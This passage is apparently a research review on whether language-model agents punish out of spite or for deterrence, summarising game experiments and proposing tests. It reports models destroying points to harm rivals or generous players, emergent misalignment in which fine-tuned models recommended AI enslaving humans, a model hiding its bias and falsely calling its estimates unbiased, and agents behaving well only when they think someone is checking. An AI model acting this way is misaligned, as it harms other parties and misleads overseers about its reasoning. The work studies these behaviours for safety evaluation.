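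GPT-4o almost always punished on someone else's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. If this were mainly revenge, it should have done the opposite. But the offences differed, because GPT-4o's own partner had only failed to give, while the offender in the other test had taken something, and a model might well treat taking as worse.

Each of these punishments is costly harm, but the cost was low. In the simple model of spite used earlier, paying 6 to take 30 is worthwhile for anyone whose degree of spite β is above 0.2. The language models were also told that future interaction was uncertain, so they could have been punishing as a deterrent.

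### Does the price matter?

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with simulated participants run on four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or by splits from 16:14 to 20:10. The participant had 10 points and could give some up to wipe out the divider's earnings. The number required varied from 0 to 9. Each of the 60 rounds had a new pair of players, so a punisher could not expect to benefit from better behaviour later.

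People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. All four models punished more often than people did. The models punished much more at a 16:14 split than at an equal one, but their punishment hardly changed as the split became more unequal. At a price of 9, punishing a player for a 16:14 split destroys 25 points, though that player kept only one point more than an equal share.

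When punishing was more expensive, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, cut back on it less than people did, and DeepSeek-V3 cut back even less. GPT-3.5 punished more.

In a person, such indifference to price would suggest a strong wish to see the offender suffer. A participant with β above about 0.56 towards unfair dividers, and no spite towards fair ones, would pay every price in this experiment. There is a simpler explanation for a language model, which isn't paid for the points it keeps and may have learned that punishment is the right response to unfairness. Liu and colleagues also think the models may be following such a rule with little adjustment for circumstances.

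Liu and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of the punishment to something like emotion, because punishment fell when they stopped asking participants about their feelings. In the main experiment, each participant rated how pleasant or unpleasant and how intense its feelings were after seeing the split. Without these ratings, punishment fell more for three of the four models than it did for people. However, a question about feelings may also suggest to a model that it ought to be upset. Ruling this out would require a comparison with questions that draw attention to the unfairness without asking about emotion.

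Each simulated participant also played a role based on the age, sex and personality scores, including sensitivity to injustice, of one of the human participants. Liu and colleagues found that models without these descriptions behaved less like people, so the main results partly reflect how a model portrays a particular person.

### Groups that can punish or reward

Testing whether punishment keeps a group cooperating requires repeated choices. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group. In the group with sanctions, each agent also had a separate budget of 20 tokens.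 It could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another member or to give another member 1, and it kept whatever it didn't spend.

People in the experiment that this design copies punished more than they rewarded, with a ratio of 1.66. Every model did the reverse.

| Model | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
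| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that this preference for rewards raises doubts about whether the models understand deterrence. But the groups of ordinary models had little to deter, since none of their agents ever free rode, which the study defined as contributing 5 tokens or less in a round. A reward only moves tokens from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys the token spent and three more, so punishing is the worse choice if rewards are enough to keep contributions high.

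Punishment cost the o3-mini agents about 10.5 tokens each per round, judging by their earnings. An agent earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes or imposes sanctions, and each token that an agent contributes adds 0.6 to the group's total. Given their contributions, the GPT-4o agents should have earned about 48.2 tokens each, and they earned almost exactly that. The o3-mini agents should have earned about 47.5 but earned only 37.0. Rewards don't change the total, so punishment must account for the difference.

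The o3-mini agents therefore lost more through punishment than they gained through cooperation. On average, they would have been better off contributing nothing and punishing no one. If that was true of every agent, their punishment was conflict under both definitions. But the researchers could afford only one run with this model, so a single feud may explain the result.

The o1-mini agents free rode 69 per cent of the time and joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. One agent's stated reasoning was that, without any way to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would earn it the most.

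### Punishing the most generous

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave small models the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. A player could again pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player.

The option to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human data that Teo uses for comparison, but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

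Some of the models also punished the wrong players. The next table shows how much more or less punishment a player received for each extra token they contributed. A positive number means players who contributed more were punished more.

| Parameters | All rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
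| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The antisocial punishment by the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models can't have begun as revenge, because it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo suggests that these models react to whichever contribution stands out. There is no clear trend with size, and the 7-billion model changes direction between the first round and the rest of the game. Teo warns that the pattern also shifts with the wording and needs replication. The 32-billion model did punish low contributors more, as most people do.

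Teo also looked for revenge by comparing how much punishment a model received in one round with how much it handed out in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every size, between −0.13 and 0.12, and Teo concludes that the models do not retaliate. But the experiment gave them little chance to, because the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what everyone contributed in the current round but not whether anyone had punished the model before. People in the human experiment at least knew that somebody had punished them.

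The recorded amount of punishment is probably too low, because the models answered in free text and the software recorded no punishment when it could not find a number in an answer. Teo expects this to have had little effect on the comparisons between targets.

### Rules that nobody voted for

In the studies so far, each model decided for itself whether to punish. *Internal vs. External* compares two ways a group could come to have a rule requiring punishment. Its agents all ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B and played in groups of six. Under one method, they started without rules, and every ten rounds each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote. Under the other, a search program wrote sets of rules, tested them in simulations and kept improving the most successful. The agents then had to follow the best set it found.

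In the public goods game, the search produced a rule to contribute all 10 tokens each round and another to spend 1 token punishing anyone who did not. According to the paper, none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed punishment. They preferred minimum contributions, redistribution and general appeals to fairness. On a measure of how well the group did, with a maximum of about 0.60, the evolved rules scored 0.472 and the rules that groups adopted by vote scored 0.376.

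The claim about punishment needs qualifying. The paper's list of voted rules includes a 5 per cent penalty for contributing too little, which is a sanction, though no agent has to pay to impose it. Also, only 10 of the 30 groups played the public goods game. The others played a trading game or gathered resources on a grid, so they had less reason to think of paying to punish free riders.

The paper attributes this to a self-governing group's reluctance to authorise sanctions against its own members. The agents had particular reason to be cautious because an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so losing 3 tokens could get an agent eliminated. That threat also makes punishment less clearly costly to the punisher, since an agent that pays 1 token to take 3 from a rival gains 2 tokens relative to that rival.

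The score also does not show whether the gains from punishment made up for the losses. It rewards use of the common pool and survival, and it subtracts points for free riding within a team, but not for tokens that punishment destroys.

Agents can also keep enforcing an evolved rule after it stops helping the group. When the researchers changed the game so that the pool returned only 0.75 tokens for every token contributed, cooperation made the group poorer. The agents with evolved rules were still required to contribute everything and punish anyone who held back. They now had the worst score, 0.477, compared with 0.513 for agents without rules and 0.536 for agents that voted on their own. Punishing someone for refusing to waste tokens is costly harm that enforces cooperation, and if everyone would be better off without the rule, it is also conflict by the welfare-loss definition.

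When an agent punishes because its rules require it, the punishment reveals very little about what the agent wants, because a model might follow the same instruction whether or not it wanted free riders to suffer.

### Giving up points to lower a rival's

A model may also harm a rival that has broken no agreement. *neuralFOMO* had eight models choose among four ways of awarding points to themselves and a rival. Each model could change its choice after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and again after being told which option the rival had supposedly picked. The table gives one set of options, and its last column applies the simple model of spite again.

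| Option | Points for the model | Points for the rival | Best option if β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which leaves the chooser 1 point worse off and the rival 6 points worse off. They usually justified this on ethical grounds. Given a similar set of options, Claude explained that B benefited both models and left Claude slightly ahead. Llama 4 Maverick started with moderate options and moved to ones that hurt the rival heavily, even when it lost points itself.

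A high score on the study's "self-first" measure means that the model gave up points, because the formula gives 0 to the option that earns the model most and 1 to the option that earns it least. The paper, however, treats a high score as self-interest. Llama 4 Maverick scored high on this measure and on reducing the rival's points, a combination that looks more like costly harm than ordinary selfishness.

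But choosing D may not be spite. The instructions describe the game as part of a 100-point evaluation and repeatedly state whether the model is winning. D is the best option for finishing ahead, because it puts the model 5 points in front, while A leaves it 2 behind. A player who only wanted to win would choose D without caring whether the rival suffered. To test for spite, the experimenters would have to remove the contest.

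*neuralFOMO* also asked models how much it bothered them when another model did better. Their average ratings ranged from 4.7 to 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that a lesser model might surpass it. But when asked directly, the models mostly denied behaving enviously. The paper acknowledges that models may claim emotions they don't have, or give the answers they think people want. These ratings are much weaker evidence than the points a model gives up.

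### How much the prompt decides

A single sentence about mistakes ended GPT-4's grudge, and a question about feelings made several models punish more. Other changes had less predictable effects. Teo gave models the same costly sanction under four names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". The 14-billion-parameter model contributed an average of 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt used "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". The 7-billion-parameter model contributed the most under "fee". If the models were responding mainly to the threat of losing 3 tokens, the name should have made little difference.

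Models' training text also probably includes a great deal about these games. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, as did Akata and colleagues, but a Prisoner's Dilemma is still easy to recognise from its payoffs. Li and Shirado did not announce that their public goods game would be repeated, partly because models might have learned from their training text that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games.

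Teo found some evidence of this kind of recall. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one, which is consistent with the theory of repeated games. But telling the model that it was in the final round almost never made it contribute less. Teo concludes that such models recall a response suited to the type of game instead of working out what to do in the current round. This may be true only of smaller models, since Gemini 3 Pro reacted sharply to the last round.

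Li and Shirado's prompts also begin by telling the model that it is participating in a study, and *neuralFOMO*'s prompts mention an evaluation. A model might punish because it has learned that people in such experiments do, or hold back because the prompt suggests that someone will judge its answer. It could therefore punish a real business partner either more or less than it does in these experiments.

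The results also go out of date quickly. In Affonso's games, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8 per cent of the time and the later Gemini 3 Flash 57 per cent. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. The newest models in any of these experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Affonso tested them only on games with a fixed set of opponents. The most detailed studies of paying to punish used older or smaller models, so their figures are a poor guide to how readily the latest models would do it.

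## Testing whether an agent's harm is enforcement or spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems that sometimes punish, so how often a model punishes doesn't show whether it is spiteful. What would count as strong evidence of spite is an open problem.

Under Taylor's behavioural definition, a system prefers a consequence if, across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely. One punishment in one game can't establish such a preference, but the agent's choices across a well-chosen set of situations might.

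### Two reasons to pay

The simple model of spite used so far leaves out the future. Let β again be the weight that A puts on B's losses, and let D be what A expects to gain later because the punishment changes what others do. Paying 1 to make B lose 3 then changes A's utility by

−1 + 3β + D,

so A punishes if 3β + D is more than 1. When the punishment can't influence anyone, D is 0 and A pays only if β is above 1/3. If A has no spite, β is 0 and A pays only if D is above 1. In the ten-round example D was 18, because A earned 3 instead of 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds.

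The two reasons can also add up. If β is 0.2 and D is 0.5, the total is 1.1, so A punishes. Neither reason would have been enough alone, so it would be a mistake to attribute the punishment to only one of them.

Strong spite also reduces the value of deterrence to A. In the ten-round example, renewed cooperation is worth 18 to each agent, and a spiteful A subtracts β times B's gain from its own. D is therefore 18 × (1 − β). When β is 1, D is 0, so A gains nothing from B's renewed cooperation, though it will still accept a loss to hurt B.

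### Four agents in eight situations

Four hypothetical agents can each pay 1 to take 3 from someone. The enforcer has no spite and punishes only if D is above 1. The generally spiteful agent has a β of 0.5 towards everyone. The retributive agent has a β of 0.5 towards people who have broken a rule and 0 towards everyone else. The commitment keeper has no spite either, but it has promised to punish every violator and cares enough about keeping its word to pay 1.

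The situations differ in whether the target is a violator or innocent, whether the game continues or has reached its last round, and whether the harm is visible or hidden from everyone who could react to it.

| Target | Situation | Enforcer | Generally spiteful | Retributive | Commitment keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | More rounds, seen | Harms | Harms | Harms | Harms |
| Violator | More rounds, hidden | Refrains | Harms | Harms | Harms |
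| Violator | Last round, seen | Refrains | Harms | Harms | Harms |
| Violator | Last round, hidden | Refrains | Harms | Harms | Harms |
| Innocent | More rounds, seen | Refrains | Depends on retaliation | Refrains | Refrains |
| Innocent | More rounds, hidden | Refrains | Harms | Refrains | Refrains |
| Innocent | Last round, seen | Refrains | Harms | Refrains | Refrains |
| Innocent | Last round, hidden | Refrains | Harms | Refrains | Refrains |

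All four agents behave alike in the top row, which covers most punishment experiments. The enforcer differs from the others by letting violators go once punishing them has no further use. Many people in the hidden-punishment experiments punished them anyway. The generally spiteful agent differs by also harming the innocent.

While the game continues, we can learn little about an agent's spite from whether it openly harms an innocent person. The spiteful agent gains −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 from the harm, so it holds back if it expects to lose more than that to retaliation. An agent without spite might do the harm to look tough, as the chain store did. Harm to an innocent person is better evidence of spite when it is hidden or comes in the last round.

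The predictions depend on what the agent believes, and it may not believe what the experimenter tells it. If D would be 18 when B finds out, an enforcer who sees a 6 per cent chance of that expects to gain 1.08, so it pays to inflict the harm. It would then look retributive even though it was only being cautious. The experimenter is also always an audience for a language model, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

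Agents also make mistakes, so a single choice can't show whether harm is enforcement or spite. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg use inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals by working out which ones would make its actions sensible and updating the odds after each action. In their animations, a blue figure moves boxes while a red one tries to reach a star in time. Their model estimates how much weight red's success has in blue's reward. This weight is β with the sign reversed. The estimates closely matched people's judgements of whether blue meant to help or hinder (a correlation of 0.93).

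The same reasoning applies to the grid. Suppose that the four agents are equally likely at the start, and that each does what the table predicts 90 per cent of the time. An agent punishes a violator in one hidden last round and spares an innocent person in another. The enforcer and the generally spiteful agent now each have a probability of 5 per cent, while the retributive agent and the commitment keeper each have a probability of 45 per cent. More trials of the same kind would make the first two even less likely, but would not show whether the agent is retributive or keeping a commitment.

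Wu and colleagues also let blue have a goal about how it appears, so it can want to hinder while looking helpful. A spiteful agent that wants to pass for an enforcer would behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking.

### Retribution or a promise?

The retributive agent and the commitment keeper make the same choice in all eight situations, although only the retributive agent wants violators to suffer. Other variations might lead them to choose differently.

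One test is to vary whether the agent ever made a promise. A commitment keeper that has promised nothing has no reason to punish in a hidden last round, while a retributive agent still does. An experimenter could also release the agent from its promise. The release has to come from someone with the authority to give it, such as the agent's designer. It can't come from the offender, because a promise that offenders could talk their way out of would not deter them.

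Another test is to change how much harm the agent can do. If it promised to take 3 and the experimenter lets it take 6 without giving up any more itself, the commitment keeper takes 3 and the retributive agent takes 6. The experimenter can also let chance do the harm. If a violator is about to lose 3 through bad luck and the agent can prevent the loss without giving anything up, the retributive agent lets it happen. A commitment keeper who promised only to impose a fine has no reason to want the loss, but it may have no reason to prevent it either, so offering both agents a small reward for preventing it would help tell them apart.

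None of these tests work on an agent that promised to make violators suffer as much as possible. One could check whether it also keeps other kinds of promises when doing so is against its interests, such as a promise to reward someone who can no longer return the favour. If it keeps only the promises that let it hurt people, its promise is probably not the reason it harms violators.

### Price, stopping and harmless alternatives

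When harming another agent brings no future gain, a spiteful agent still does it as long as it gives up less than β of its own payoff per unit of harm. Raising that amount until the agent stops therefore measures its spite, which a yes-or-no choice at one amount can't do. Liu and colleagues used a design close to this one with language models, but the amount given up may not affect the choices of models that gain nothing by keeping points.

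The price test can also vary the amount of harm. A cheat in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2, so a fine of 3 is enough to deter cheating. An enforcer that can either pay 1 to fine the cheat 3 or pay 2 to fine it 6 chooses the smaller fine. An agent with a β of 0.5 and no interest in deterrence chooses the larger fine, because that fine is worth −2 + (0.5 × 6) = 1 to it and the smaller one is worth −1 + (0.5 × 3) = 0.5.

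An enforcer should also stop once it has what it wants. Suppose the punishment comes in three steps, each lowering the punisher's payoff by 1/3 and B's by 1. After the first step, B hands its remaining moves to a program that always cooperates. An enforcer then has nothing left to gain, so it stops. For an agent with a β of 0.5 towards violators, each further step is worth −1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6, so it carries on. This test needs to be private too. If other potential cheats are watching, an enforcer may finish the punishment to show them that switching to cooperation partway through won't spare them the rest, which was Farrell and Maskin's difficulty with forgiveness.

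Offering A a harmless alternative would let us detect much weaker spite. Suppose A can either pay 1 to take 3 from B or pay 0.9 for a lock that stops B from cheating again and protects A's future equally well. An enforcer buys the lock and saves 0.1. A spiteful agent, who values each unit of B's loss at β, prefers the punishment if 3β is more than 0.1. That requires a β above 1/30, a tenth of the 1/3 needed to make punishment worthwhile for its own sake.

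Choosing punishment over rewards suggests spite only if rewards would have been equally effective. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a token spent on punishment had three times the effect of one spent on rewards, so an agent that punished may have just wanted the stronger incentive. The language models still preferred rewards, which is some evidence against spite.

### How vengefulness can arise because it deters

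We have so far treated enforcement and retribution as separate motives. Their origins are harder to separate, since a desire for revenge can spread because it deters others.

Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) traces to Güth and Yaari (1992). People in these models act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

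Suppose A and B meet once. If B cooperates, each gets 3. If B cheats, B gets 5 and A gets 0, and A can then give up 1 to reduce B's payoff by 3. If A is forgiving, A never does this, so B cheats. If A is vengeful, A would do it, leaving B with 2, so B cooperates if B can tell that A is vengeful. The vengeful A then gets 3 without having to take revenge, while the forgiving A gets 0.

The argument can fail if B can't tell who is vengeful. Let v be the share of vengeful people in the population. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3v to B, which is more than 3 whenever v is below 2/3. Below that share, everyone cheats, the vengeful get −1 and the forgiving get 0, so vengefulness dies out. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem. They also describe a mimicry problem. If people can recognise the vengeful, it should be advantageous to look vengeful without taking revenge.

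Friedman and Singh argue that small groups can overcome both problems. Group size could matter partly because each person has more influence in a small group. In a group of four, each member meets three others, so if one person turns vengeful, the share of vengeful people another member meets can rise from 1/3 to 2/3, which is enough to remove the gain from cheating. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, prove a related result for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In small groups, a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds even though the players are anonymous, and the players nearly always end up splitting the money equally.

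Vengeance doesn't always sustain cooperation. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models people who can make mistakes, both in how they act and in judging how vengeful others are. The model has two possible long-run results. In one, only forgiving people survive and nobody gains from cooperation. In the other, vengeful and forgiving people coexist and both do better.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that such models usually restrict agents to playing an equilibrium of the game defined by their own preferences. Without that restriction, an agent could care only about its own payoff and still follow a fixed policy of punishing cheats. This agent is the commitment keeper, and it deters cheating as well as the retributive agent does. Deterrence alone would then not explain why evolution favours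 a desire to punish over a policy of punishing. For AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that wanting to punish may be simpler to learn than working out when punishment is useful.

An agent shaped in this way should still fail the hidden and last-round tests. Its history helps predict what it will do elsewhere, because a desire that arose as a deterrent can persist when nobody is left to deter.

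### What training rewards

Training could produce such a desire without anyone noticing. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of agents that learn to cooperate under grim trigger. Once they cooperate, no agent defects, so none carries out its threat. An agent that would take 3 from a defector, one that would take 300 and one that would defect forever all earn the same 3 per round, so training doesn't favor the mildest.

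If deliberate mistakes were added during training, agents would sometimes have to carry out their threats, and those with milder threats would score better. But this would only discourage excessive harm, because a retributive agent that wants to take exactly 3 scores the same as an enforcer that takes 3 for practical reasons.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that the reward in reinforcement learning leaves an agent's motives largely undetermined. The agent tries out different actions and different reasons for them, but the reward depends only on the actions. The paper argues that developers should try to influence the reasons as well.

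Some kinds of training reward harm directly. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring agent, an agent with 10 points that faces a rival with 11 gains by giving up 1 point to remove 3 of the rival's, because it then wins by 9 to 8. Wanting the rival to lose would help an agent win such a contest. An agent can also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. A system may also generalise badly. In work summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious advice and recommended that AI enslave humans. The rate of such answers reached 50 per cent in some cases.

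To reduce spite, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes selecting agents on their own scores instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, rewarding agents for benefiting others, and removing examples of pointless retaliation from the training data. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there, but they need a test that distinguishes spite from justified punishment, or they will train away deterrence too.

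The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring traits such as spitefulness and punitiveness to understanding how they emerge. It treats a model's character as a set of traits that tend to occur together in its training text. If that is right, a model that is cruel in unrelated conversations would be more likely to be punishing out of spite, though this link would need testing.

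### Is the punishment proportionate?

Harshness seems to be a sign of spite. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested for harshness by giving language models short stories in which someone breaks an agreement or harms another person without justification. In one story, a knight breaks his oath to obey the ruler of a small kingdom. The model chose among three punishments: one too harsh for the harm done, one proportionate and one too lenient.

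Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger models were more likely to choose the proportionate punishment. Size made little difference among models without that training. Chan and colleagues also told the models either that the two characters would never meet again or that they would keep meeting indefinitely, but this made no significant difference for any model in any game.

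That comparison is an early version of the last-round test, and the models did not respond as enforcers should. But they did not respond to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, so they were probably ignoring the information altogether. They also lost nothing by choosing a harsher punishment. The stories were unreliable too. People wrote 94 of the punishment stories and a language model wrote 294. When Chan and colleagues rechecked a sample of the model-written stories, they rejected 30 per cent of those that hired reviewers had passed, often because the supposedly lenient punishment wasn't lenient. The models tested are long out of date, so the study matters mainly for its method.

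Whether a punishment is proportionate to the harm is also a poor guide to its motive. Suppose cheating gains 2 and harms the victim by 3, but only one cheat in four gets caught. A fine of 3 matches the harm but costs a cheat only 0.75 on average, so it deters nobody. To deter cheating, the fine has to exceed 8. An enforcer would therefore look harsher than a retributive agent who believes in an eye for an eye. A researcher can use harshness as evidence only after working out how much punishment is needed to deter cheating.

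### Comparing a punisher with a selfish actor

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) measure cooperation by comparing what happened with what a self-interested actor would have caused in the same position. They hold the other agents' behaviour fixed and let the researcher choose how far ahead to look and whom to include.

Suppose one applies this to the broken agreement and compares the two players' total payoffs. In the first round, B gets 5 and A gets 0. A selfish actor who considered only this round would not punish B, so the total would stay at 5. A's punishment reduces the total to 1, so it scores −4.

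Over ten rounds, the score depends on whether B returns to cooperation only when punished. If so, a selfish actor would punish too, and A's punishment scores 0 because it was no more cooperative than self-interest required, even though it may have saved the relationship. If B would have cooperated anyway, a selfish actor who knew this would have kept the money, and A's punishment scores −4 again. A well-meaning enforcer who misjudged B then gets the same score as a spiteful agent.

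Punishing a stranger can earn a positive score. Suppose the punisher loses 1 and the offender loses 3, but the punishment leads the offender to treat later partners better, who gain a total of 6. The punishment scores −4 if only the punisher and offender count, and +2 if the later partners count too. A selfish agent would not punish in this case, because the benefit goes to others.

The measure is useful for finding punishment that does more harm than good, but it isn't meant to identify motives. A retributive agent whose anger happens to protect later partners would also score +2. In a hidden last round, the generally spiteful agent, the retributive agent and the commitment keeper would all score −4.

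### Asking for reasons

Language models often write out their reasoning, but reading it may not be enough to tell why an agent punishes. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent in a public goods game that decided not to punish because doing so might start a cycle of retaliation, and planned to watch for free riders first. Another kept its tokens in the last round because there would be no later cooperation or punishment to consider. Both thought about consequences, as an enforcer would. But everyone in the first agent's group had contributed, so its restraint doesn't distinguish it from a retributive agent, which would also have had nobody to punish.

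Stated reasons may also leave out what drives a choice. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, on behalf of a user thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its estimate. On another task, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that their estimates were unbiased when they were not. A model could similarly cite deterrence for harm it did out of spite, as people do when they justify revenge.

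Researchers might instead ask another language model to judge the motive, but it may overlook spite. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares people's and models' explanations of a story in which an employee discovers that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, but at most 1 per cent of those from Google's Gemma 4 12B did. Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when the story gave the employee a grudge.

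A model acting as judge may therefore recognise spite when the transcript supplies a reason for it and overlook it otherwise. Wu and Shi also trained simple classifiers on Gemma's internal activity to measure how strongly it represented each motive. For the wish to harm, they found no significant gap between the classifiers' measurements and Gemma's ratings, so Gemma did not seem to represent a stronger wish to harm than it reported. Similar classifiers might one day detect a punisher's own wish to harm, but Wu and Shi studied how a model judges someone else's motives.

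### Testing one property at a time

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes breaking down behaviour in games into separate properties and testing each in many settings. These properties include spite, the punishment of norm-breakers, how much an agent discounts the future, and whether it assumes its reputation will matter.

This would make the grid much easier to interpret, because some of these properties, such as patience (δ), help determine D. In the endless Prisoner's Dilemma with costly punishment, paying 1 to save future cooperation was worthwhile only if δ was at least 1/3. A researcher could measure an agent's δ with a task that harms nobody, such as a choice between points now and more points later. If δ were 0.2 and the agent still paid to punish, the future of that relationship could not explain the payment, even in the top row, where all four agents behave alike.

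Separate tests would also catch agents that don't understand their situation. The models that Teo studied mostly ignored the last round, so punishing in that round would not have shown that they were retributive. Some of them punished generous players in the grid, which looks like general spite but may have been only a reflex. Harm to the innocent is good evidence of spite only if the agent responds sensibly in other tests to how much punishing reduces its own payoff and whether more rounds remain.

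If the list of properties omits or misdescribes an important one, the results of testing each property separately may not predict how an agent behaves when all its properties operate together. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using simulated games to check such predictions. Taylor recommends comparing different tests of the same trait, seeing which predicts behaviour in new settings, and checking that small changes in wording don't reverse the result.

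### Would less spiteful agents be easier to exploit?

If an agent's vengefulness deters others, removing it could leave the agent worse off. In the single meeting between A and B, a vengeful A got 3 and a forgiving A got 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that an AI system with a reputation for being less spiteful might receive worse offers from competitors, including those with harmful aims.

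The Center expects the effect to be small. Others may not respond to a change in an agent's spite, because they may not know about it or may already have committed to a course of action. The Center also thinks reducing spite matters most in systems whose developers have failed to give them the right goals, and making those systems easier to exploit is less of a loss. Overall, it considers reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

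The first part of this reply also weakens the case that training might favour spite as a commitment device. Spite works that way only if others notice it, so training is less likely to favour it for this reason if they mostly don't. Training could still favour it if agents know one another well in training and meet strangers afterwards, but the Center would have to show that this is the usual case.

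Deterrence doesn't require spite. An agent that keeps a commitment to take 3 from every cheat is as well protected as one that enjoys doing so, provided that others believe the commitment. The committed agent's designer can also limit the punishment and cancel it after a mistake. A spiteful agent minds fighting less and values winning more than an agent that cares only about its own share, so it rejects settlements that the self-interested agent would accept.

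Whether developers can teach one without the other is an open question. Taylor proposes to study it by training models to resist exploitation and measuring whether they become more punitive. *Avalon-M1* (2026) provides a little encouraging evidence. Language-model agents trained on collective rewards became less spiteful towards other groups but also less trusting. They continued to cooperate where the rules enforced cooperation or it benefited them within the episode, and cooperated less where they had to rely on trust. In a stag hunt, where hunting together is worthwhile only if enough others join in, one agent explained its hesitation by the risk that too few would. Such caution protects an agent from being let down without any wish to make others suffer, although the experiment did not test whether the agents could deter deliberate exploitation.
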